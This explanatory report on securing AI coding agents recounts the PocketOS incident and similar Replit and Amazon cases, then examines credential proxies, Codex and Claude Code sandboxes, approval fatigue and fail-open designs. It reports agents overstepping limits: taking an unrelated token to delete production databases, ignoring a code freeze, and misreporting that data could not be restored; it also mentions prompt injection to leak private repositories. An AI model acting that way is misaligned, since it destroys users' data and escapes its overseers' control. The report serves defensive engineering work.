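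An advisory tool on a one-way link is easy to disconnect because the plant loses only the tool's advice. Connections that carry logins, time signals or other services into the plant are harder to cut. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, a notice to water utilities about later joint guidance, encourages them to map every connection into OT and remove the dependencies that would break isolation. It also encourages them to test a plan for disconnecting in stages and to keep a paper copy. The April zero-trust guide warns that aggressive isolation can itself cause a shutdown or a safety incident, so security staff need to agree with the operators beforehand on what can run alone and for how long.

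Isolation also does nothing about an intruder already inside, as Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. His company sells the internal controls he recommends, but his point follows from CISA's own planning assumptions.

### Who has to comply

Almost none of this guidance is binding. By its own disclaimer, the December document imposes no requirements, and any action taken under it is voluntary. The advice on agents is general guidance, and the April guide consists of recommendations. CISA urges operators to follow CI Fortify but does not order them to. US nuclear plants, by contrast, must comply with the NRC's cyber security rule.

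The US military comes closest to having requirements of its own. In November 2025 the Pentagon published 105 zero-trust activities and outcomes for operational technology (OT), 84 of them at the minimum level, called "target". According to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*, the document describes them as "high-level requirements for system owners". On 8 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a guide to zero trust in OT, intended mainly for national security systems, the military and its contractors. MeriTalk reported that the announcement set no deadline for adopting it.

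Voluntary advice can become binding through a contract. If a refinery's purchase agreement requires the supplier to disclose AI features and let the operator disable them, the supplier has to comply even though no regulator requires these terms.

There is little public evidence of what operators do in practice. The December document doesn't say how many plants have connected AI tools or which design they use. In the April guide, CISA and its partners state that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. Some modern industrial protocols have secure versions, but these are often turned off to simplify integration or keep older equipment working. On a network without these protections, a "read-only" tool may be read-only just because nobody has programmed it to write.

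In a trade article reposted on longform.social, Winebrenner, an executive at the security company Elisity, argues that operators can't plan to work without third parties until they can list them, and adds, "Most operators can't." This is the most direct claim about practice, but he has a product to sell and offers no survey to support it. If he is right, many operators would also struggle to find out whether an AI feature in a supplier's product is already reading from their control network.

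## Coding agents with production credentials: the PocketOS deletion of 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or given it access to the live database, but it found a token in a file and used it for the deletion.

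The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a hosting company. PocketOS's founder and Railway have both published accounts, which agree on nearly every step up to the deletion and differ mainly over the token and the backups.

### From a staging task to a deleted database

Software companies usually run at least two copies of a system. Customers use the production copy, and developers try out changes on the staging copy. The agent was working on the staging copy, so that should have been the only copy it could break.

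Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the next day, gave this sequence:

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent a single "volumeDelete" request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the hosting service commands.
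5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. He did not know that it could do anything else.

Railway published its account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the following Tuesday. In it, Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the token had account scope, which covers everything the customer owns. Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as staging. Users can also grant specific permissions to an outside application through OAuth. Crane had complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning unlimited, and on this evidence he was wrong. But Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the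 choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

PocketOS's regular backups were in the same volume as the data. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. At least one customer, tlonny, had worried in the help-forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too.

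It is less clear why the agent deleted a production volume when it was working in staging. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume's ID. Many news reports called this a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened, and recommends relying on session logs instead. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, but its warning is sound. The main facts don't depend on the agent's explanation, because Railway confirmed the token and the request.

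### The date, the outage and the recovered data

Crane dated the deletion to Friday 24 April, writing in a post on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" and later calling the day a Friday. The AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. ABC News reporter Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, implied that it happened on 25 April, the day of Crane's post.

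The complete outage lasted less than 30 hours, but neither company has published its exact length. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, gives 30 hours, apparently from Crane's post, where that is the time between the deletion and his writing. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The missing three months of data stayed missing for about two days. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

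Railway recovered the data on Sunday 26 April, according to Leib. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, dated 27 April, possibly because of a time difference, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery, so reports of a permanent three-month loss are out of date. However, nobody independent has checked that every record was restored.

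Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Crane had tagged him on X within ten minutes of the deletion, yet more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It evidently took most of the two days to get the problem to someone who could solve it.

Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, even for customers who haven't set up backups. PocketOS could hardly have counted on getting one. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API request. A Railway employee replied in that customer's help thread that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*).

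### Written rules and enforced limits

PocketOS had given the agent explicit rules. One, written in capitals with an expletive, was never to guess. Another, which the agent later quoted as part of its "system rules", prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. A sensible developer would have understood that the rule's purpose covered databases too. But git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a deletion request to Railway is not a git command, so even a filter that blocked every forbidden git command would have let the request through.

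These rules were only procedural barriers, but Crane also quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop tool calls from altering production. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic after the recovery, so the guardrails' failure to stop the request remains unexplained.

Railway enforced two limits in software. The first was a token check, which worked correctly but did not prevent the deletion because the token was valid for the whole account. The second was a delay, announced in August 2025, that let customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours (*Restore Deleted Volumes*, 2025). For eight months, the delay applied only to deletions made through the web dashboard, so customers could not undo a deletion that a program made through the API. Programs were therefore exempt, although they can do the most damage in nine seconds. This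 clearly violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation.

Crane had granted himself the token for another job and left it where the agent could read it. Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a fully permissioned token, which makes the agent's access sound deliberate.

### Which change would have stopped the deletion

| Change | Would the agent have deleted the production database? | What PocketOS could still have lost |
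|---|---|---|
| A token limited to domain operations | No | Its domain settings |
| Only staging credentials within the agent's reach | No, provided staging had its own volume | The staging copy |
| A 48-hour delay on API deletions | Yes, but reversibly | Service until someone restored the volume |
| Daily backups under a separate account | Yes | Up to a day of records, and the time needed to restore the rest |

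Railway would have refused the deletion request if the token had permitted only domain changes. However, the tokens Abdelwahab describes are restricted to a workspace or project, but not to particular operations. PocketOS's domains presumably belonged to its production environment, so a correctly chosen project token would have covered production and might still have been able to delete the volume. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but that seems true only of where the token could be used. Crane wants tokens limited by operation as well, which this task required.

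PocketOS could have separated its credentials without waiting for Railway, by giving the agent a staging token and keeping production tokens off the machine it used. Staging and production resources have to be separate too. If they shared a volume, as the agent's explanation suggests they might have, a staging token could perhaps have deleted it.

**Delayed deletion.** A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay before volumes are deleted. The change also delays deletion of the backups. The delay protects every customer, including people who choose the wrong volume themselves, but only if someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 3 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours end at 3 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work.

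The delay also applies only to the deletion of whole volumes. An agent with a database password can erase the tables inside a volume without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally erased tables this way asked for the same kind of rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway's safeguard was for deleted volumes.

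**Backups in a separate account** would have preserved the data but not prevented the deletion. That account's credentials must also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent can delete both copies. With a daily copy there, PocketOS would have been missing at most a day of reservations, rather than three months, while it waited for Railway. In August 2026, Railway's documentation still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

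Crane's first demand was a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the volume's name, would not meet this demand because an agent can look up the name and type it. A text message to the owner's phone would be better, and email would also work if the agent cannot access the inbox.

Guardrails, the Railway product named in the title of the company's statement, would not have prevented the deletion either. At the time, it let administrators impose two restrictions on other members of a workspace, both of which limited how services could be exposed to the public internet.

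### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service. Although he had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but a rollback worked.

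The freeze was only an instruction, with no technical control to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion should never have been possible, and that the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically. With that separation, an agent working on the development database cannot reach the live data even if it ignores its instructions. Its changes can still affect production when developers release them. If an agent removes a column from the development database and someone releases that change without reading it, the column can disappear from production too.

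In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. These sources said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. What counts as the cause of the interruption is disputed.

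Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error". The engineer had broader permissions than expected because someone had misconfigured the access controls, and Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China.

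The two accounts are compatible, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent's choice caused it that day. Amazon's argument is a good reason to fix the permissions, but the agent may still have made a difference, because an engineer with the same access might have made a small repair and never considered deleting everything. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production. Approval still depends on human judgment, but software can block access without it.

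Narrower permissions are harder to design when deleting things is part of the job. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's Claude Code when the tool destroyed the live network, services and database, including years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not correctly distinguish real resources from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev eventually recovered his data with help from AWS. A token without permission to delete would have prevented the accident but also the cleanup, so he needed one that could delete only the duplicates.

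### Short-lived tokens

A long-lived token works until someone cancels it, even if its owner forgot about it months ago. A short-lived token has an expiry time, after which the service rejects it.

If Crane had needed to change a domain once a month, each time with a token that expired after 15 minutes, a working token would have existed for only 15 minutes in a month of about 720 hours, or 0.03% of the time. An agent that found the token and tried to use it at any other time would have got an error message.

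Expiry limits how long a token works, but does little to limit the damage someone can do with it in that time. Fifteen minutes is enough for a hundred nine-second deletions, so short-lived tokens also need a narrow scope. They need a safe method of renewal as well. Many systems issue a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new short-lived tokens. If the refresh token is in a file the agent can read, the agent can keep renewing its access.

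Railway offers short-lived tokens through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI applications to tools. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which workspaces and projects the application may reach, and doesn't have to store a token on disk. The application then gets a fixed set of tools. This prevents an agent from inventing new operations but not from misusing the tools it has, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong. The MCP server also doesn't help while an old account token is still in a file, because an agent that can run commands can use that token to call the API directly.

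### An identity for the agent

When the agent used Crane's token, Railway treated the request like any other from his account. Abdelwahab writes that the API responded just as it would have to a developer's script. Because the agent had no separate identity, Railway couldn't apply a rule that allowed Crane, but not his coding agent, to delete production volumes.

One way to support such a rule is to issue a token that names both the person and the agent. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, has a field for the user on whose behalf a program is acting and another for the program itself. The service can then permit only operations that are on both lists:

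permitted operations = the user's permissions ∩ the agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means what the two sets have in common. Suppose Crane may change domains, restart services, delete volumes and read logs, and his agent may restart services and read logs. When the agent acts for Crane, it can still only restart services and read logs. It doesn't gain his permission to change domains or delete volumes, and Crane keeps all of his own access. The service also records who did what, so an investigator doesn't have to ask the agent.

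The Amazon case suggests why a separate list of permissions for the agent matters. If an agent inherits an engineer's access, it also inherits any mistake in the engineer's permissions. With a separate list, that mistake would give the agent excess access only if the agent's own list were wrong too.

But giving the agent a separate identity would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the agent looked for a different credential when it ran into trouble during its task. The user's credentials also have to be stored where the agent cannot read them. An agent that runs under its user's account on a laptop can usually read that user's files, and the hosting company can't detect that the agent, rather than the user, is using the user's token.

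### A proxy that adds the credential

A credential proxy is a program that sits between the agent and a service and holds the token for it. For a domain change, it might work as follows:

1. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a token.
2. The proxy identifies the agent and its task, for example from the connection on which the request arrived.
3. It checks the operation and the target against an allowlist for that task.
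4. If both are permitted, it fetches the token from a protected store, adds it to the request and forwards the request to the service over an encrypted connection.
5. It removes any credentials from the reply before passing it back.

The agent cannot copy the token into a file, reveal it in a log or use it for something else, because it never has the token.

The third step is harder than it looks because Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which requests for very different operations go to the same web address. A proxy that checks only the address cannot distinguish a request to add a domain from one to delete a database, so it has to read the request's contents. Searching them for the word "domain" would not be safe, because GraphQL allows several operations in one request and lets the sender give their results arbitrary labels. A safer proxy accepts only a few prepared requests,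 in which the agent can fill in a domain name but not change the operation. It should also refuse requests that create new tokens, since the agent would receive the new token in the reply.

However, the proxy can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If PocketOS had put its account token in a proxy that added it to every request, the agent could have deleted the same volume without seeing the token, because Railway would have received a valid request from a trusted source.

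The danger grows if several agents share a proxy. For example, one agent might maintain staging while another releases software to production, with the proxy holding a token for each. If the proxy chooses the token based on the volume named in the request, the staging agent can name a production volume and the proxy will add the production token. The proxy should instead choose the token based on which agent sent the request. The staging agent's requests then always carry the staging token, and Railway rejects any that concern production. This is close to Hardy's remedy, in which the right to use a file comes from whoever requests the operation.

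Even then, the proxy cannot check whether a permitted request reflects what the user wants. An attacker could plant an instruction in a bug report so that an agent that manages domains points a customer's booking site at the attacker's server. The allowlist would permit that request. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions researchers who tricked a GitHub agent into leaking data from private repositories. Hiding an agent's credentials does not by itself prevent that kind of misuse. The proxy could hold requests like these until a person approves them on another device.

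A proxy is still useful because it gives engineers one small program to check instead of every file an agent might read. The proxy itself also needs protection, since an intruder who takes it over can use every token it holds. If it runs on the developer's laptop under the developer's own account, the agent may be able to find and read its stored tokens unless the operating system prevents it.

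## Confining an agent's commands: the Codex sandbox

A credential proxy protects only the tokens stored in it. An agent running under its user's account can still open the user's other files and connect to anything the laptop can reach. Limiting this access requires a sandbox, in which the operating system checks what the agent's commands do. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes the sandbox in Codex, the company's coding agent.

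Codex for Windows still had no sandbox in September 2025. OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or let Codex run everything without restriction. A sandbox lets the agent work on its own within fixed limits and ask only when it needs to cross them.

### One command from request to decision

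Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug in a booking program, and Codex wants to run the program's tests. The model runs in the cloud. A program on the laptop, called the harness, carries out the model's requests. Wiesen and Vaughan (2026), in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*, describe the main steps:

1. The model asks the harness to run the tests.
2. The harness applies the session's permission profile, which defines the files that commands may read or write and whether they may use the network.
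3. It turns the profile into rules for the laptop's operating system, which starts the command under those rules.
4. The tests start other programs, and each of them inherits the same limits.
5. When one of these programs tries to write a file or open a connection, the operating system allows or refuses the attempt.
6. The harness examines the result. If the sandbox seems to have blocked something, the harness can ask the developer for approval, widen the limits and run the command again.

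The operating system allows or blocks each attempt to write a file or connect to the network, whichever program makes it, so its limits aren't tied to one program as PocketOS's rule about git was. It doesn't have to interpret the command, so the limits still apply when the command runs a test suite, which may contain thousands of lines that nobody has read.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what a command can access, from the approval policy, which controls when Codex must stop and ask for approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits automatically. If the developer approves wider limits, it enforces those instead, so the protection then depends on what the developer approved.

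### The defaults and what they cost

Codex has three built-in profiles, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. One is read-only, one removes the local restrictions altogether and has "danger" in its name, and the one between them, `:workspace`, suits ordinary programming. The workspace is the folder the developer is working in, typically a copy of a project's code. OpenAI gives a reason for each of this profile's limits and concedes several costs:

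| Default | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commands may write in the workspace, except in control directories such as `.git` and `.codex` | Codex can edit code without asking about every change, but cannot directly change its own settings or the scripts that Git runs automatically | Harmful edits elsewhere in the workspace are still possible |
| Commands may read most files that the user can read | Compilers and other tools need libraries and settings from outside the project | Secrets elsewhere on the machine may be readable, such as API keys in configuration files |
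| Commands have no network access | A command cannot upload what it has read | Downloading a library needs extra permission |

The second default depends heavily on the third. Under these settings, an agent in PocketOS's position could have read the token, but its command could not have sent the deletion request to Railway. However, a developer working on a hosted staging copy would probably have allowed connections to Railway, and the request would then have gone through. Anyone who turns on network access should therefore consider limiting what commands may read.

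Data can still leave the laptop when the network is turned off for commands, because the harness has to communicate with the model. If a Codex command prints a password and the harness passes the output to the model, the password has left the laptop. Anthropic likewise warns users of Claude Code, its own coding agent, that isolation does not change what they send to the model, including the files it reads.

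OpenAI also concedes that files written inside the sandbox can cause harm later, when a program outside it uses them. The developer's other programs run with the developer's full permissions, so they can do things the sandboxed command could not. Biba's reading rule would forbid the developer to use anything the agent had written, which would make the agent useless. Reviewing the changes first is more practical, but it is a procedural safeguard. OpenAI relies partly on training the model to use its access as the user intended, which again protects the developer only while the model uses its access that way.

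### Enforcement on macOS, Linux and Windows

| System | How it limits writing | How it cuts off the network |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt rules generated for the command | A Seatbelt rule that denies outgoing connections |
| Linux | A restricted view of the file system, set up by a program called bubblewrap | A network namespace with no link to the outside |
| Windows | File permissions combined with a restricted identity | A separate user account that the firewall blocks |

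Seatbelt is part of macOS. Codex writes rules in Seatbelt's language each time it starts a command, so it can set different limits for each command.

On Linux, OpenAI tells users to install bubblewrap, which uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a program its own view of part of the machine. A command in its own network namespace has no outside connection, and neither does any program it starts. Vaughan (2026), in *Running Codex Safely*, adds that another namespace hides the machine's other running programs, and that a kernel filter called seccomp restricts which requests the command may make to the kernel. A month earlier, he named Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files, instead of bubblewrap. A team that has to document its barriers should therefore check which mechanism its version of Codex uses.

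Windows took more work because it had no ready-made equivalent. Wiesen's team first considered Microsoft's existing tools. AppContainer, the native sandbox for Windows apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may run almost anything. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated Codex from the developer's files and tools, and it isn't available on Windows Home.

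OpenAI also rejected Mandatory Integrity Control, which enforces Biba's writing rule in Windows. It could have run Codex at low integrity and relabelled the workspace as low integrity so that Codex could write to it. But every other low-integrity program on the computer could then have written to the workspace too.

OpenAI instead creates a special identity, `sandbox-write`, and lets it write in the workspace but not in the control directories. Windows then allows a write only if it passes two checks. The account running the command must have permission, and so must at least one identity on a separate restricted list, which includes `sandbox-write`.

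Blocking the network was harder. The first prototype changed settings that tell programs how to connect, so that Git and package installers failed when they tried to reach the internet. But programs could ignore those settings, and plenty of software would have done so without being designed to evade them. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". Software applied it, but it was not automatic isolation because it worked only on programs that followed the settings.

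Windows Firewall can block traffic reliably, but OpenAI couldn't write a rule that matched only the sandboxed commands. Blocking Python, for example, would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. The current design instead identifies sandboxed commands by the Windows account they run under. During setup, which needs an administrator's permission, Codex creates two accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Commands that need the network run under the other (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*).

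Windows by default stops one user from reading another's profile folder, which holds documents and many programs' settings, so the separate accounts would have protected secrets stored there. Codex's setup deliberately gives the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's folder because ordinary tools would otherwise fail. Commands in the sandbox can therefore read a token saved there in a plain text file. Vaughan notes that they can't use credentials encrypted with Windows' Data Protection API, because those are tied to the developer's account.

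### What different sandboxes share with the host

OpenAI chose to restrict commands in the developer's existing environment instead of moving them into a container or a virtual machine. Many developers have customized their laptops over years, and reproducing that setup elsewhere takes work. Some tools also have to run on the laptop itself.

The drawback is that the commands share more with the host (the laptop), including its kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel enforces the permissions, so if a flaw in it lets a program bypass them, every sandbox that relies on that kernel can fail. A Linux container packages a program with its own files but still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an intruder who defeats that kernel still has to get through the virtualisation software.

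| Arrangement | Kernel | Files that commands can reach | Parts of the agent outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex sandbox | The host's | Most of the user's files for reading, the workspace for writing | The harness |
| Claude Code's sandboxed Bash tool | The host's | The host's files, within configured limits | Built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks |
| Claude Code in a Linux container | The host's | The container's files and any shared folders | None |
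| Claude Code in a virtual machine | Its own | The machine's own disk and any shared folders | None |
| External sandbox | Its own | The virtual machine's own files and any shared folders | The whole agent |

Claude Code's sandbox for Bash, a program that runs typed commands, uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, according to Learn Anthropic, an unofficial summary. Anthropic states that this sandbox restricts only Bash commands. Claude Code's file tools, its connections to outside tools through MCP, and its hooks (programs it runs automatically at set moments) run directly on the host. A developer who has turned the sandbox on could easily assume that it covers these too. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine confines them as well.

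In the last arrangement, the agent runs on the laptop but sends its commands to a separate virtual machine. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that work with Claude Code, Codex and another agent called Pi. The virtual machine can access only the project folders the user shares and the network hosts the user allows. Willison considered putting the agent inside the virtual machine too, but decided that keeping it outside makes the boundary easier to audit and prevents the agent from modifying itself. He also wants the protection to work equally well for cheaper models, which he considers more prone to mistakes and prompt injection.

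A virtual machine can keep a developer's other files out of an agent's reach, but it can't protect the folder that the agent is supposed to change. Anthropic gives the same warning about every arrangement that makes the project writable. If the folder contains the logic for a plant's safety controllers, the agent can change that logic even inside the strongest virtual machine, so the plant needs a separate check before anyone loads the files into a controller.

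### Why frequent approval becomes a habit

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced the company's sandbox and reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal usage. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. The two figures cannot be combined because they describe different groups, and Anthropic's own engineers may work differently from its customers. The 84% figure also measures interruptions, not accidents.

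A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts.

A test using commands that reviewers should have stopped provides better evidence. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that human testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. People may well read plans properly because they are larger decisions and come up less often, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

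Developers who are asked to approve many commands can quickly start clicking without reading. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, needs ten seconds to read each one, and will meet one dangerous command in 1,000. Reading them all takes about 17 minutes a day and turns up one command to refuse every ten working days on average. Approving the harmless commands unread has no bad consequences, so the developer gets used to doing it. When the dangerous prompt appears in the same box with the same button, the developer may approve it out of habit.

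If a sandbox removes 84 of the 100 daily prompts and the dangerous command still triggers one, the share of prompts that are dangerous rises from one in 1,000 to one in 160. Reading the remaining 16 takes less than three minutes a day. They are also more informative, because each one now means that a command would go beyond the sandbox's limits.

Anthropic's auto mode instead uses an additional AI check, called a classifier, to decide whether a command may proceed. In the test that Hyrax describes, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, since it was making auto mode the default for several of its plans, but the gap is large. The classifier still missed 116 commands. If its errors were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one of six dangerous commands would get past it.

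Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxes are safe but have not replaced such judgments because someone has to configure each new capability, which makes for a lot of upkeep. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic still argues for fixed limits on files, networks and execution, and against depending solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. When both methods are used, the sandbox limits the damage from commands that the classifier misses, and the classifier can stop some harmful commands that the sandbox permits.

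### Failing open and failing closed

A sandbox can also be missing altogether. GitLab, a service for storing and building software, runs agents in automated jobs called flows, on machines called runners. It isolates flows with Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a program that limits what a flow can read, write and connect to.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the runtime may be missing from the software image a project uses, or may lack the privileges to set up the isolation. In either case, the flow still runs by default, with a warning in the job's log. GitLab's network rules then no longer apply, and the agent can reach anything the runner can.

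This barrier fails open, meaning that operations proceed when it breaks down, whereas a barrier that fails closed would stop them. Failing open is sometimes right, as with an electric lock on a fire exit, because trapping people is worse than letting a thief out. The signalling computer on the Cambrian line failed open after the 2017 restart, when it resumed sending trains out but without their speed restrictions. GitLab says its default lets flows continue to run, which is convenient but a much weaker reason for failing open than keeping people from being trapped.

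The warning is unlikely to help much when the job succeeds. Suppose a company runs 200 flows a day and an update to its software image removes the sandbox. If someone notices the warning after 30 days, 6,000 flows will have run unprotected, apparently normally. If the sandbox had failed closed, the first flow would have stopped and somebody would have complained that morning.

GitLab later added a setting that makes the job fail instead. According to GitLab, the sandbox became generally available in version 18.8 and the setting arrived in 19.6. GitLab releases versions monthly, so customers had the sandbox for roughly ten months before they could require it this way. Administrators have to turn the setting on, and a project cannot override it in its configuration file. However, GitLab warns that it cannot guarantee isolation where a project supplies its own image or setup script, because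 the project then controls the program that the check looks for.

The setup script runs outside the sandbox, and GitLab warns that the access tokens of whoever started the flow are present while it runs. Someone who can edit the project's configuration can therefore affect what runs with a colleague's credentials. GitLab reads that configuration only from the project's main branch, which gives reviewers a chance to catch a bad change before it takes effect.

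A system that fails closed on errors can still allow access when a rule is missing. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes rules for which tools an agent may use. If the service that looks up the rules has a persistent error, the agent gets no tools. But if a tool has no rule, the agent may always use it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would instead deny access unless a rule allowed it.

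Claude Code offers a similar choice. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial copy of its documentation, organisations that need a sandbox can use the `failIfUnavailable` setting to make a missing sandbox a hard failure. Where failing closed would be too disruptive, GitLab suggests also restricting outgoing traffic with a firewall on the runner's host. If the firewall is configured to block that traffic, it still does so when the sandbox does not start.

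### Testing that a sandbox is in force

A test of the sandbox, like a test of any automatic barrier, has to attempt something forbidden. It also needs a comparison, because an attempt can fail for unrelated reasons. If a website is down, a connection to it will fail with or without a sandbox.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write a harmless file in the workspace | Succeeds | None needed, since this shows that the test itself works |
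| Write a harmless file in a folder outside the permitted ones | Refused | The same user can write there without the sandbox |
| Connect to a test site that is not on the allowlist | Refused | The site answers from outside the sandbox |
| Read a dummy secret in a blocked folder | Refused | The same user can read it without the sandbox |

Codex's default profile allows broad reads, so the last attempt would usually succeed under it. The team has to base the expected results on the limits it chose.

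The test should use the same image, account and settings as the real job. GitLab recommends a flow that prints evidence to the log, so reviewers can see the refusals there. Asking the agent whether it is in a sandbox gives much weaker evidence, since the model may just repeat its instructions.

A tester who tried only Git and package installers in OpenAI's first Windows prototype would have seen them fail to connect and wrongly concluded that the network was blocked. A test program that ignores the usual connection settings would have shown that it was still reachable. Teams should repeat the test after changing the image, the operating system or the allowlist, and preferably on a schedule too, because an update may accidentally remove a barrier.

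### How an allowlisted service extends an agent's reach

Most useful work requires some network access, so teams allow a few services and block the rest. But each allowed service has its own connections and privileges. InfoQ (2026) points out that package registries, source-control systems and internal development services become part of what an agent can attack. Ordinary software carries this risk too, but an agent can look for an unintended path through an allowed service.

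Suppose a chemical plant uses an agent to maintain the software on its reporting server. The sandbox lets the agent connect only to the company's code store and build server. The build server has a credential to install new versions on the reporting server, which can read and write the plant's database of safety limits. The database isn't on any allowlist, and the agent has no password for it. But if the build server installs whatever the agent submits, the agent's code can run on a machine that can change those limits.

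The build server is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, so this chain can occur without any component malfunctioning. A list of permitted addresses therefore needs to be accompanied by a list of what the service at each address will do at the agent's request.

Broad lists make that second list impractical. GitLab offers a set of recommended domains, off by default, with more than 100 entries for package registries, code hosts and cloud services. It warns that someone could use these domains to take data out, and advises turning the set on only when necessary and in trusted environments. Many of these services are open to the public, so a rule that permits the address cannot by itself control whose account receives the data.

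The same problem exists within one machine. GitLab has a setting that opens all Unix sockets, the channels local programs use to communicate. The setting is off by default because a local program may have far more authority than the agent that contacts it.

In GitLab's flexible mode, a project can add domains to the list an administrator has approved. In strict mode, GitLab ignores these additions but still applies the project's extra prohibitions, so a project can only tighten the limits. Strict mode prevents a busy team from gradually widening its own agent's reach, but the team has to ask an administrator whenever it needs a new service.

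Even a carefully chosen list needs revision. InfoQ reports that failures along permitted outgoing paths were among the reasons Anthropic changed its containment designs. In the plant, the team could keep both destinations and still break the chain by requiring an engineer to approve each installation and giving the reporting server a read-only database account. If the engineer approves a bad version without reading it, the read-only account will still prevent it from changing the limits.

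## Test systems connected to live ones: missile warning in 1979, AI evaluations in 2026

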